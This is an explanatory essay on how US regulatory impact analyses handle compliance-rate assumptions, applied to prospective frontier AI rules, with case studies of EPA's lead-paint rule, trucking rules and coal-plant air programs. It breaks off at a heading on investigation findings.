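# Compliance-rate assumptions in regulatory impact analyses of frontier AI rules

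## How a US regulatory impact analysis treats compliance

Before a US federal agency issues a major rule, its economists estimate the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. Any such estimate requires an assumption about how many of the regulated firms will comply. Agencies usually assume that all of them will comply completely, which is called the full-compliance assumption.

Agencies have mostly applied the assumption to industries with many firms and a long record of inspections, such as construction. A rule for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, would be a less typical case. There are only a few of these companies, and the press and their rivals watch them closely. The harm that worries regulators, a single event causing mass death or very large damage, has no track record. California's SB 53, a 2025 state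 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

An analyst who assumes full compliance with such a rule can easily also assume that the danger falls as a result. Formal compliance means only that a company does what the text of the rule requires. A duty's effectiveness is the fraction of the targeted risk it removes when firms carry it out fully. Effectiveness can be zero, because a company can file every report on time and train the same dangerous model it would have trained anyway.

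### Who requires the analysis and who reviews it

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their significant rules and to prepare a fuller analysis of the largest ones. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, a 2004 memo by Graham, puts the general threshold for the fuller analysis at an annual effect on the economy of $100 million.

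John Graham then ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews the drafts. An agency with a significant rule sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the country needs the rule, and estimates of its costs and benefits. The 1993 order also says that an agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs, and that it should pick the alternative with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else.

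OMB's instructions to analysts are in Circular A-4. The 2003 and 2023 editions differ on compliance.

Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that the analysis OIRA requires ignores the distributional and fiscal goals of tax and transfer rules. Their objection has little force for a safety rule, because the method was designed to count benefits like reduced harm. They also grant that economic analysis is useful when it helps officials judge whether compliance costs are worth it, and to judge that, officials need to know how much compliance to expect.

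### Baseline, policy scenario and break-even

The analysis centers on comparing two forecasts, the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule, and the policy scenario, which is what will happen with it. In the third edition of its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, published in December 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns its economists not to confuse this with a comparison of the world before and after a rule, since the world would have changed in the meantime anyway.

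Suppose a country has forty fireworks factories, and fires in them do $10 million of damage a year. An agency proposes that each factory install heat detectors, which would cost $50,000 a year per factory, or $2 million in all. Owners are already replacing their oldest buildings, so damage would fall to $8 million a year without the rule. With the rule, it would fall to $5 million. The rule's benefit is the difference between these two forecasts, $3 million, and its net benefit is $1 million. An analyst who instead compared damage before and after the rule would credit the detectors with $5 million and report a net benefit of $3 million.

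If nobody knows how many fires the detectors would prevent, the analyst can calculate how large the benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis, or threshold analysis in OMB's terms. The detectors cost $2 million a year and the fires would do $8 million of damage, so the detectors pay for themselves if they prevent a quarter of the damage. A fire engineer who can't give a precise estimate may still be able to say whether a quarter is plausible.

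Break-even analysis still requires judgment, but on a question that somebody might be able to answer. It is likely to be the main tool available for AI catastrophes, because there is no series of past events to average over. The break-even figure still depends on forecasts, so it will be wrong if the analyst misjudges the baseline or how many factories will actually install working detectors.

### Why there are so few frontier developers

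OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly frontier AI developers. Meta and xAI are usually included too, and several Chinese companies are close behind, though mostly beyond the reach of a US rule. The list is short mainly because training a leading model is expensive. It takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, data centers that draw as much electricity as a town, and engineers with rare experience. The cost has also risen with each generation of models, so some companies that could afford one generation have dropped out of the next.

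In an industry of ten thousand builders, an analyst can treat a 90% compliance rate as a stable average. With five companies, a single defection lowers the rate among firms from 100% to 80%. The rate also doesn't show which company defected. If that company has the most capable model, 80% compliance among firms may cover much less than 80% of the risk.

Compliance can also be measured as the share of its duties that a firm carries out. OMB allowed for both measures in 2023, when it asked agencies to describe either the percentage of regulated entities in significant noncompliance or the level of compliance across them. For frontier developers, the share of duties is probably more informative, since a famous company is less likely to refuse outright than to comply only in part.

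### What the guidance says

The 2003 Circular, the version now in force, gives the least guidance on compliance. According to a side-by-side comparison by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023), both it and the 2023 draft revision list the degree of compliance with existing regulations among the factors an analyst should weigh when building a baseline. But the 2003 Circular has no section on how far firms will comply with the new rule under analysis, so an agency can assume full compliance or 70% compliance without violating any instruction.

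The September 17, 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force because President Trump's Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to reinstate it and to revoke the 2023 version with all its accompanying documents. OMB issued the memo doing so on February 12, 2025. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, contains no later memo on Circular A-4, so an agency drafting an AI rule in December 2026 should expect to work under the 2003 version.

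The same order requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal when it proposes a new one, and it has OMB set a total for the added costs of each agency's rules. Benefits do not count toward this total. An agency that assumes full compliance uses up part of its total on costs that noncompliant firms will never incur. The order exempts regulations issued with respect to a national security function, and a reporting rule for frontier developers might qualify.

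OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) said much more about compliance. It called full compliance "often a reasonable default", but only if there was no evidence of under-compliance or over-compliance, or if the question made no material difference to the result. Otherwise, an agency that assumed full compliance should generally try to explain why it expected firms to comply, and whether a different design of the rule would make compliance more likely. OMB also suggested that agencies describe their enforcement plans and the staff and money they would have for them.

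OMB also wrote that under-compliance often happens when complying costs a firm more than it expects to lose by not complying. The expected loss depends on the penalty and the odds of getting caught. In a hypothetical case, a $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection amounts to an expected loss of $100,000, which alone would not persuade a firm to run a $5 million testing program.

But frontier developers also risk losing customers, staff and the goodwill of legislators. OMB named uncertainty, risk aversion and the preferences of consumers or shareholders among the reasons why some firms do more than a rule requires. These pressures should be strong for a closely watched company wherever outsiders can see a breach. Outsiders can easily spot a missing report, but they can't easily tell that a company ran a test in a hurry on an early version of the model. Full compliance is therefore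 probably a more reasonable assumption for duties to publish than for duties to test well, and a single rate for the whole rule would hide that difference.

OMB added a warning against accounting for incomplete compliance by simply discounting the total. If high costs drive the noncompliance, the analyst should estimate costs separately for firms that comply and firms that don't. EPA makes the stronger point that net benefits can be positive or negative depending on which firms fail to comply.

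Suppose the fireworks rule still costs $2 million a year in total, but thirty modern factories pay $20,000 each and ten old ones pay $140,000 each. Detectors prevent $40,000 of damage a year at every factory. With full compliance, the benefit is $1.6 million and the rule loses $400,000 a year. If the ten old factories ignore the rule, the benefit drops to $1.2 million and the cost to $600,000, so the estimated result becomes a gain of $600,000. Noncompliance can also turn a gain into a loss if the factories that ignore the rule are the ones where detectors would have prevented the most damage, and this is the case to worry about with frontier developers. When noncompliance is unrelated to cost or danger, costs and benefits shrink in proportion, so a rule with a net gain still has one, and a rule with a net loss still has one.

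EPA's guidelines are the most demanding of the three texts. Under them, analysts should generally base the assumed compliance rate for a new rule on how the sector complied with related rules. If the industry has not been regulated before, they should expect compliance in line with similar regulations of similar entities. In most cases they should present a full-compliance scenario alongside alternatives supported by evidence such as monitoring data, inspections and enforcement actions. Whenever they depart from full compliance, they should discuss how sensitive the result is to the assumed rate.

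EPA is also strict about consistency. If firms are ignoring an existing rule and the new one does not address the reason, the analyst should probably assume the same compliance shortfall in the policy scenario, since there is no reason to expect those firms to start complying.

The standing of EPA's guidelines is less secure than when the agency published them, because they cite the 2023 Circular as current guidance in several places and OMB has since withdrawn it. The reasoning in the compliance section doesn't depend on those citations. A bigger limit is that EPA wrote the guidelines for its own economists. A federal rule on frontier AI would more likely come from the Commerce Department, whose analysts follow OMB's Circular and may or may not consult EPA's guidelines.

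Still, the most useful sentence in the three documents for an AI rule is EPA's instruction to look for analogues when an industry has no regulatory history. Frontier AI developers are a handful of rich, technically sophisticated companies that know more about their product than their regulator does. Large carmakers, power companies and chemical plants resemble them more closely than small building contractors do, and an analyst could cite evidence of how those firms behaved under particular rules.

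### Why analysts start from full compliance anyway

There are decent reasons to assume full compliance by default, and the best is that it avoids counting the same reduction twice. Suppose the plants in a region emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. A rule caps their total at 60 tons, and the agency credits it with a reduction of 40, but some plants cheat and the region still emits 75. A later rule lowers the cap to 50. An analyst who starts from the 60 tons already allowed will credit the later rule with 10 tons. An analyst who starts from the actual 75 tons and assumes that everyone obeys the new cap will credit it with 25. In the second case, the two rules are credited with 65 tons in total, although emissions can have fallen by only 50, so 15 tons are counted twice.

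EPA gives this problem as a reason to assume full compliance with existing rules in the baseline. The assumption lets analysts isolate what a new rule adds, and it makes the effects estimated in separate analyses add up to what a single analysis would have found. For example, EPA finalized a rule on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides on March 10, 2005, and a rule on mercury from coal-fired power plants five days later. The equipment that would control the first two pollutants would also catch some mercury, so EPA's analysts included that reduction in the baseline for the mercury rule and credited the rule with a much smaller reduction than they otherwise would have.

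Assuming full compliance can badly mislead an agency when a rule's only purpose is to improve compliance. Suppose the agency proposes more inspectors and better monitors for the region with the 60-ton cap and 75 tons of real emissions. Against a baseline of full compliance, the rule would appear to achieve nothing, because the baseline leaves out the 15 tons of excess emissions. OMB warned in 2023 that this assumption would attribute zero benefits to the new rule, along with zero or underestimated costs. For such cases, EPA recommends a "current practice" baseline built from data on what firms actually do. Its example is leaded gasoline, which EPA banned partly because drivers were putting it into cars that needed unleaded.

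The remaining reason is that assuming full compliance requires no data. An agency regulating an industry for the first time has no inspection record, and readers are more likely to ask for the source of a figure below 100% than of 100% itself, though 100% is just as much a guess.

These reasons don't apply equally well to frontier AI. Double counting is a danger where federal rules overlap, and frontier developers have had few federal rules of this kind. However, EPA tells its analysts to include final state regulations in the baseline, so a federal analyst following that guidance would treat the duties in California's SB 53 as already in force. A federal rule that repeated those duties would then seem to add almost nothing, unless the analyst had evidence that developers were not meeting them. The main remaining reason to assume 100% compliance is that it requires no data, which is more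 a reason to use the figure than evidence that it is accurate.

An analysis needs more than an accurate compliance rate to estimate a rule's benefits. EPA asks its analysts to trace a regulation's effects on economic behavior, then on the environment, and then on people. Compliance covers only the first step. The later steps are reasonably well understood for an emissions cap, because a plant that complies emits fewer tons and exposure studies link tons to illness. Nobody has worked them out for a duty to report on a dangerous model. The report has to reach someone who understands it, has the power to act, and acts in time, so assuming 100% compliance does not estimate how much danger the rule removes.

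### What firms would do without the rule

Frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, and most have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability level triggers. They did this largely under voluntary commitments that no law enforced when the companies made them. The baseline in a regulatory impact analysis is the world without the rule, so it includes any measure a firm would take anyway, and the analyst cannot credit that measure to the rule.

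In the fireworks example, at the original prices, suppose that ten of the forty factories would install heat detectors even without the rule because their insurers insist. The $500,000 they spend is then not a cost of the rule, so the rule's cost falls from $2 million to $1.5 million. The fires their detectors prevent are not a benefit of the rule either. If all forty factories are alike, the benefit falls from $3 million to $2.25 million and the net benefit from $1 million to $750,000. An agency that removed the $500,000 from the costs but kept the full $3 million in benefits would report a net benefit of $1.5 million, twice the true figure.

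OMB insisted on this symmetry in 2023 and applied it to repeals as well. If an agency argues that repealing a rule will do no harm because firms will keep complying voluntarily, it cannot also claim that the repeal will save those firms money.

Voluntary measures are hard to place in or out of the baseline because firms take them for different reasons. EPA lists several, including public relations, legal risk and the wish to avoid regulation. A company that tests its models to keep Congress from regulating might test less once Congress has given up, and in that case the baseline depends partly on the threat of the rule. EPA notes that a new regulation could change participation in a voluntary program that was motivated by the threat of regulation. For cases where firms act early because they expect a rule, OMB asked agencies to count the costs and benefits of the early action together, either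 as effects of the rule or as part of the baseline, and to provide evidence that firms are acting early.

A baseline is a forecast that runs for years, so it must also account for whether developers would keep testing their models without a rule. Every leading developer tests its models today, but that settles only the first year. Competition could lead developers to test less, or a company in a hurry could quietly narrow its tests. If that is likely, a rule requiring the tests has a benefit even though it changes nothing on the day it takes effect, because it prevents that decline.

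EPA faced a similar problem in 2019, when it repealed a 2015 rule that defined which waters federal law protects. It didn't know how many states would keep regulating their waters to the 2015 standard on their own. The costs and benefits of the repeal both depended heavily on that number, so the agency used several baselines to show the range. An agency writing a testing rule for frontier developers could use one baseline in which the companies keep up their present testing and another in which they test less. The rule would cost little and do almost nothing under the first baseline, while under the second it would cost more and might prevent much more harm. The choice between them would depend on how well these companies have kept the promises they have already made.

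## The 2008 lead-paint rule, which assumed 75% compliance

In April 2008 EPA issued a lead-paint rule whose impact analysis assumed that contractors would comply on only 75% of jobs. Agencies rarely publish such a figure. The rule covered roughly 320,000 renovators, many of them one-person businesses, so their conduct is weak evidence of how five famous AI companies would behave. The analysis is still useful because it shows where economists look for a compliance rate when an industry has no record, and it can be used to test the common argument that the rate hardly matters.

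### What contractors had to do

Many American homes built before 1978 contain lead paint. Sanding it or tearing out an old window spreads lead dust. Small children swallow the dust, and it damages their developing brains. The rule covers these homes and places like daycare centers and kindergartens (EPA 2008).

A firm that disturbs more than six square feet of paint in a room, or twenty outdoors, must get a certificate from EPA and put a trained renovator in charge. The renovator must be on site while the crew posts warning signs, seals off the work area and cleans up. The crew may not use a power sander without a filtered exhaust, or a heat gun above 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. Until 2010, an owner could waive these requirements by signing a statement that no pregnant woman or child under six lived in the house.

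These duties concern how a crew works, and a crew could carry them out without measuring how much lead it left on the floor. In 2010 EPA proposed adding dust tests to about 1.6 million jobs a year. According to EPA's *Economic Analysis of the Proposed Dust Testing and Clearance Amendments* (2010), about 1.5 million of those jobs would have required only the test, and the contractor would not have had to get the dust below the federal standard. On most of the others, a contractor could have stopped after failing twice and been in full formal compliance, even though hazardous lead dust might have remained in a child's room.

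### Where the 75% came from

EPA had no inspection record for renovators, so it took the 75% figure from studies of how well construction sites followed the standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles 2022) traces the figure to OSHA's own evaluation and to a 1999 paper by the economist David Weil. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, thinks the comparison overstated how well renovators would comply. Builders and their workers have a personal reason to obey safety rules, since they can get hurt themselves, but a renovator who skips the plastic sheeting mostly endangers a family that moves back in after the crew has left.

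Her objection is a good one and applies to any borrowed compliance rate. EPA matched the two groups by trade, but it might have done better to match them by who suffers from a violation. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm outsiders, although the developer responsible would be hurt too.

Assuming 75% compliance lowered the estimated cost of the 2008 rule. EPA's *Economic Analysis for the LRRP Opt-Out and Recordkeeping Proposed Rule* (2009) puts that cost at $404 million a year, in 2005 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. If every component scales with compliance, full compliance would have cost about $539 million a year, or $135 million more. The assumption also reduced the estimated benefits by a quarter. EPA's 2010 analysis counted 7.4 million renovations a year that would use lead-safe practices. At 75% compliance, that implies about 2.5 million more that should have used them but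 would not.

EPA's assumption that accurate test kits for lead paint would be available by June 2011 changed the totals more. The kits would spare contractors needless precautions, so EPA projected that the number of lead-safe jobs under the 2008 rule would fall from 8.4 million in the first year to 4.4 million in the second. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, complained that the reader "just has to take EPA's word for it."

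For the 2006 proposal, EPA's economists had also tested compliance rates of 100%, 60% and 30%, and the ratio of benefits to costs barely changed. Their analysis of the final rule kept the 75% assumption but left out this test.

### What the inspectors found

Nobody seems to have measured how many jobs follow the rule, so there is no national figure to compare with the assumed 75%. The evidence is mostly about enforcement and is discouraging.

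Contractors had until April 22, 2010, to get certified, but JLC's *EPA Delays Enforcement of Lead-Safety Requirement, But Pleases No One* reported that in June the agency said it would take no action over missing certificates until October. Fine Homebuilding's *Uptick expected in lead paint rule enforcement* (2011) reported that by the end of 2011 EPA had conducted about 1,000 inspections and brought three claims against contractors. Dividing three by 1,000 gives 0.3%, which is not a credible estimate of the violation rate because inspectors don't visit a random sample of jobs, cases take time to build, and renovators who never applied for a certificate are hard to find.

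The rule's economists expected little enforcement. Their 2008 analysis allowed for 16 enforcement staff nationwide and conceded that "EPA does not anticipate achieving full compliance with the rule." Giles reports that the agency makes about 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year, a pace at which it would take about 290 years to visit every renovator once. She estimates that a credible program would inspect a fifth of them each year, or 64,000, roughly 60 times the current number. States can also get authority to run the program themselves, as GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) explains, so EPA's inspectors are not the only ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of Authorized State Lead-Based Paint Programs* (2025) reviews how EPA oversees those states.

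An earlier report by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, *EPA Not Effectively Implementing the Lead-Based Paint Renovation, Repair and Painting Rule* (2019), found that the agency had no effective strategy for enforcing the rule and did not review its own inspections. Among other things, it recommended that EPA identify the renovation firms working on buildings with lead paint. EPA can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing which firms the rule covers. According to NPR's *Federal watchdog warns EPA is failing to enforce lead paint abatement rules* (2019), EPA accepted two of the six recommendations, neither of which concerned inspections or enforcement. The head of its compliance office replied that the office was already doing enough.

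This evidence makes 75% look optimistic, but it is directly about only the inspectors. The cases that EPA and prosecutors did bring give some evidence about the contractors. The owner of a training company went to prison for certifying that people had finished lead-abatement courses when they had not. Other firms assured owners that there was no lead paint in the building and then took no precautions. EPA also reached many contractors at once through a 2014 settlement that required the retailer Lowe's to make sure all its contractors nationwide followed the rule.

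EPA also had weak evidence for its baseline. To estimate what the rule would add, it needed to know which precautions contractors were already taking, but it asked nine businesses out of a potential 323,000, according to Builder's *Investigation Finds Fault with EPA's Lead Paint Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Hotline Complaint Concerning Cost and Benefit Estimates* (2012) called the data limited and recommended that EPA reexamine its estimates, but EPA stood by them.

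### The argument that the rate doesn't matter

An economist could answer that none of this affects whether the lead-paint rule was worth adopting. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, made that argument about a rule the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) proposed in December 2010 to tighten the limits on truck drivers' hours. The FMCSA assumed that every driver would obey. In its comments of March 2011, which Giles quotes, the institute defended this assumption, arguing that a change in the compliance rate should have "an equal effect on costs and benefits."

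If a rule would cost $40 million and bring benefits of $104 million under full compliance, it returns $2.60 for each dollar spent. If 70% of firms comply, the cost falls to $28 million and the benefit to $72.8 million, so the return is still $2.60. In general, if full compliance costs C and brings benefits B, and a share c of firms comply, the benefit-cost ratio is cB/cC, and the c cancels. The net benefit, c(B − C), is smaller but has the same sign, so a rule worth adopting at 100% compliance is also worth adopting at 70% or 30%.

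The same logic applies to break-even analysis. If a rule must reduce a danger by 5% to cover its cost under full compliance, then at 70% compliance each complying firm must still reduce its own share of the danger by 5%.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that each firm complies either completely or not at all, and that firms that don't comply resemble those that do, both in what the rule costs them and in the harm they would otherwise cause. EPA acknowledged the second assumption, stating repeatedly in its sensitivity test that the results hold only if violations are unrelated to the likelihood of lead paint, the type of work, or who lives in the house.

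An example of 100 renovations shows how much depends on these conditions. Lead-safe work costs $400 per renovation. The precautions are worth $3,000 in each of the 30 homes with a small child and $200 in each of the other 70. These figures are invented, except for the 26% of the cost that contractors who skip the precautions still pay in the third row, for reasons explained next.

| What happens | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
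|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 jobs comply | $40,000 | $104,000 | $2.60 |
| A random 30 do nothing | $28,000 | $72,800 | $2.60 |
| A random 30 do the paperwork only | $31,120 | $72,800 | $2.34 |
| The 30 homes with children get no precautions | $28,000 | $14,000 | $0.50 |
| 30 homes without children get no precautions | $28,000 | $98,000 | $3.50 |

The compliance rate for the work itself is 70% in each of the last four rows.

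### Partial compliance and clustered violations

Giles's main complaint is that firms seldom comply either fully or not at all. They comply in part or take steps that don't work. If a quarter of the firms that train renovators were frauds, she points out, thousands of workers would know nothing about lead. If a quarter of contractors sometimes forgot to wet the plastic sheeting before throwing it away, the danger would be much smaller. An analysis could report either case as 75% compliance.

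EPA's own cost figures support her. In 2009 it proposed ending the owners' waiver and adding a checklist, which it estimated would cost $295 million a year. About $77 million of that, or 26%, was for training, certification and the checklist. A firm could pay for all of these and still scatter as much dust as before. In the table, this lowers the return from $2.60 to $2.34 per dollar, and it would raise the break-even point of any rule with similar paperwork costs by about a ninth.

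Some of the cheapest duties may also be among the most important. EPA estimated that dropping the restrictions on methods like unfiltered power sanding would have saved only $3 million of the rule's $295 million cost. A crew that keeps using an unfiltered sander but follows every other provision therefore incurs about 99% of the cost, while losing an unknown share of the benefit that is surely more than 1%.

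A drinking-water rule shows how a firm can appear to do everything required of it. Water systems must sample for lead and take further action if too many samples have high levels. Some collect extra samples at taps they know to be clean, which lowers the percentage of high samples. One investigation found that almost half the systems it studied in Georgia wrongly claimed to be sampling where lead was likely. These systems had filed their reports, so a count of missing reports would not have caught them. AI developers could do something similar under a duty to test their models, since they also choose when to test and with what.

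Giles also thinks renovators probably break the rule more often in homes with small children or in poor neighborhoods, which would make the fourth row of the table more accurate than the second. Neither she nor EPA had data on this. Violations could instead be less common in homes with toddlers, if their parents insist on the plastic sheeting. The argument against proportional scaling holds either way, because the return ranges from $0.50 to $3.50 at the same 70% compliance rate.

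For the lead rule, the institute's conclusion probably holds anyway. EPA's lower estimate of the 2009 proposal's annual benefits, which it called a crude indicator, was $866 million, and its higher estimate was about $3.1 billion. Even at the lower figure, with contractors still paying in full, the proposal's costs would exceed its benefits only if violations eliminated more than two-thirds of those benefits. The gap between EPA's two estimates is far larger than the effect of any plausible compliance rate. A rule against AI catastrophes has no comparable margin, because nobody has a credible estimate of its benefits.

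### Choosing between versions of a rule

The institute's argument is weakest when an agency has to choose between versions of a rule, and here Giles is clearly right. Suppose a random 70% of the 100 renovations would comply, and spot checks costing $2,000 would raise compliance to 90%. Without the checks, the net benefit is $44,800. With them it is 90% of $64,000, less $2,000, or $55,600, so the checks add $10,800. An analyst who assumes full compliance reports a net benefit of $64,000 without the checks and $62,000 with them, and so recommends against them. The same bias favors exemptions and special cases, which save industry money but make a rule easier to dodge, because the analyst counts no benefits lost to evasion.

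Compliance rates can affect which version of a rule an agency should choose, even if each firm complies completely or not at all and violations are random. Under those conditions, a rule's ratio of benefits to costs is the same whatever the compliance rate. But two versions of a rule can produce different rates, and agencies are supposed to pick the version with the largest net benefit.

A National Research Council committee had objected on similar grounds in 2002, in a report on how EPA estimates the health benefits of air-pollution rules. It recommended changing the assumption of 100% compliance because it was likely to lead the agency to neglect the cost and effectiveness of different ways to implement and enforce a rule.

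Assuming 75% compliance instead of 100% does not ensure that an analysis counts the benefit of measures that raise compliance, as the lead rule shows. The checklist in the 2009 proposal required contractors to give owners and occupants a record of the precautions they had taken, which EPA wrote would improve compliance. EPA's cost tables assume 75% compliance throughout and include about $31 million a year for the checklist, but its benefit tables have no entry for it.

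A rough calculation suggests what that entry might have been. If the lower benefit estimate of $866 million reflects 75% compliance, and benefits and the other costs rise in proportion to compliance, each additional percentage point would be worth about $8 million a year. The checklist would then have repaid its cost by raising compliance from 75% to about 79%. This counts only the homes that were losing the waiver, although the checklist also applied to all the others.

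EPA adopted the checklist anyway in 2010, when it also ended the waiver. So a provision that appears to add only costs can survive, at least when it is adopted with a larger change that has big benefits. Giles, who spent years watching rule writers drop such provisions, describes a strong pressure to do so, but it did not prevail here.

FMCSA ran into the same difficulty with trucks. In January 2011, weeks after proposing the tighter limits on drivers' hours, it published an analysis of electronic recorders that would track those hours. According to FMCSA's *Electronic On-Board Recorders and Hours-of-Service Supporting Documents* (2011), the recorders were meant to improve compliance with the hours rules. They could not have done so if every driver already obeyed the rules, as the agency had assumed in December.

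The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, has estimated the value of better compliance on its own. EDF (2018) reported that making sure contractors follow the lead rule would protect about 211,000 children born that year, with future benefits of $4.5 billion and a cost of about $1.4 billion.

### Whether to pick a lower number

Unlike the Research Council, Giles does not want agencies to replace 100% with a more realistic rate. She calls 75% "100 percent compliance with a different hat" because it changes the arithmetic but not the rule. Agencies seldom have data to support a particular rate, and an administration that disliked a rule could pick one to suit its purpose. She also objects to the message the assumption sends, and suspects that few people who commented on the lead rule knew EPA had planned on a quarter of the intended beneficiaries going unprotected.

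She would instead let analysts assume 100% compliance only if the rule contains measures that make it likely and the analysis includes their cost. Her model is EPA's 2021 rule on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that are potent greenhouse gases. Smuggling has undermined Europe's limits on them. As issued, EPA's rule required an electronic check of importers' allowances before a shipment could enter, banned the disposable containers smugglers favor, and required a code on each container so buyers could see whether it was legal. When she wrote, the rule was too new to have a compliance record. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the container ban and the codes because EPA lacked the authority to impose them.

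She is right that a compliance rate applied evenly to costs and benefits is almost useless to a rule writer, and EPA's sensitivity test was a waste of effort for that reason. But the test would have been informative, even with guessed numbers, if EPA had varied who complies and with which duties, as the table above suggests. Under her own proposal, an agency would report 100% compliance for a rule that it only hopes will come close. Good design raises compliance, but someone still has to forecast the resulting rate.

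She criticized the 2010 edition of EPA's guidelines. EPA has since moved toward the approach she rejected, and in the 2024 edition it asks for scenarios below full compliance where there is evidence for them.

Her strongest practical objection, the lack of data, has less force for frontier developers. No analyst could have predicted which of 320,000 renovators would keep using their old sanders, but with five companies, an analyst can consider which duties each would be tempted to skimp on and how much of the danger depends on those duties.

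## Coal power plants under two air pollution rules

The main reason to expect frontier developers to comply almost fully is that they are easy to find, whereas the contractors who ignored the lead-paint rule were mostly small businesses that EPA had trouble finding. Even a small agency can watch five companies. Large companies also have lawyers and compliance officers who know what the law requires, the money to comply, and reputations to protect. Giles writes that senior environmental officials often tell the public a version of this argument, that large companies comply and the violations are mainly at small ones.

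Coal-fired power plants are a good test of whether companies comply with a rule when they are few and easy to find. In 2005, 25 companies produced about 70% of US coal-fired electricity, and regulators knew where every plant was. From 1995 on, the same plants operated under two federal air pollution rules. Their owners complied almost perfectly with one, while EPA or an environmental group sued most of the largest companies for violating the other.

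### The Acid Rain Program

Coal plants emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain that damages forests and lakes. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which took effect in 1995 and capped power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions. In 2023 it covered 3,236 generating units, according to EPA's *Progress Report*. EPA issues allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and companies can use them, sell them or save them for later. A plant that emits 10,000 tons in a year must hold 10,000 allowances at the end of that year. The owner can install a scrubber to remove the sulfur, burn coal with less sulfur, or buy allowances from someone else.

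EPA knows how much each coal plant emits because monitors in the smokestack measure it continuously. Companies must check the monitors against gases of known concentration every day, do a wider version of the same check every quarter, and compare the monitors with a separate EPA-approved measuring method once or twice a year (EPA Office of Inspector General, *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems*, 2019).

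A company might still be tempted to let its monitor break down at a convenient moment. The program discourages this by requiring the company to fill any gap in the data with an estimate that is probably higher than its real emissions. Suppose a plant emits 50 tons a day, its monitor fails for ten days, and it must report 80 tons a day instead. The owner then needs 300 extra allowances, so each day the monitor stays broken costs money.

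Companies submit their data electronically each quarter, and EPA's software flags gaps and inconsistencies before they become violations. At the end of the year, EPA compares each plant's emissions with its allowances. An owner who falls short gets a lower limit the next year and owes an automatic penalty, which is higher than the price of the missing allowances. EPA can collect the penalty without suing.

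Giles puts compliance at over 99%, measured as the share of facilities that held enough allowances at the deadline. EPA reported 100% for 2022. This measure depends on the companies' own monitors, but there is good evidence that the monitoring data are reliable. According to EPA, more than 99% of the hourly data are measurements that passed the quality checks, and less than 1% are substitute values. The EPA Office of Inspector General examined the data from 77 randomly chosen units and found only minor errors, none of which changed whether the data met the quality requirements.

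On-site checks were much rarer. Between 2016 and mid-2018, EPA audited monitors at 16 of more than 1,000 facilities, and nine of the ten state agencies the inspectors contacted did no such audits. The Inspector General believed that only field audits can fully establish that the data are valid.

The program also shows whether compliance reduces the danger, because it measures the pollution itself. If every company holds enough allowances, total emissions over the years cannot exceed the number of allowances issued. Emissions from power plants fell to 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024). Not all of the decline was due to the program, because EPA later added other rules for power plants and railroad deregulation made low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship.

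### New Source Review

The second rule, New Source Review, is older. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national standards for new plants but exempted existing ones, because Congress expected owners to modernize or replace them over time. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major new plant or makes a "major modification" to an old one. The permit requires modern pollution controls.

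*Air Pollution* (2012), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, describes the two-step test for whether a project is a major modification. The project must be a physical or operational change to the plant, and it must cause a significant net increase in emissions, which for sulfur dioxide means 40 tons a year. The first step excludes "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement," which EPA judges case by case from the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. In the second step, the owner may offset an increase with reductions the plant made in the previous five years, and may leave out any increase due to growing demand for electricity.

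Suppose a company spends $30 million on new tubes for a 35-year-old boiler that keeps breaking down. The repaired boiler runs for more of the year, burns more coal and emits 2,000 more tons of sulfur dioxide. The owner can argue that every plant replaces worn tubes and that customers wanted more electricity anyway. EPA can argue that a boiler gets this kind of overhaul only once in its lifetime and that the overhaul let it run more. If EPA is right, the owner may also have to buy a scrubber for several hundred million dollars.

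The owner first decides in private whether a change to the plant needs a permit. Owners who decide that an exclusion applies usually don't have to notify anyone, and under a 2007 rule many don't have to keep records of the change either. State inspectors visit the plants, but they check compliance with existing permits and can't easily tell a major overhaul from ordinary repairs. EPA officials told GAO that most owners conclude they don't need a permit.

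In 2010, 1,485 generating units dating from 1978 or earlier were still running, and 86% of them lacked the most effective equipment for controlling nitrogen oxides. Installing it in a typical coal unit cost between $108 million and $129 million. A company that interpreted the exclusions generously could therefore save a large sum at each plant, with help from its compliance staff. Citing the record of the lawsuits, Giles writes that advisers told companies to present big overhauls as routine maintenance.

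### What the investigations found

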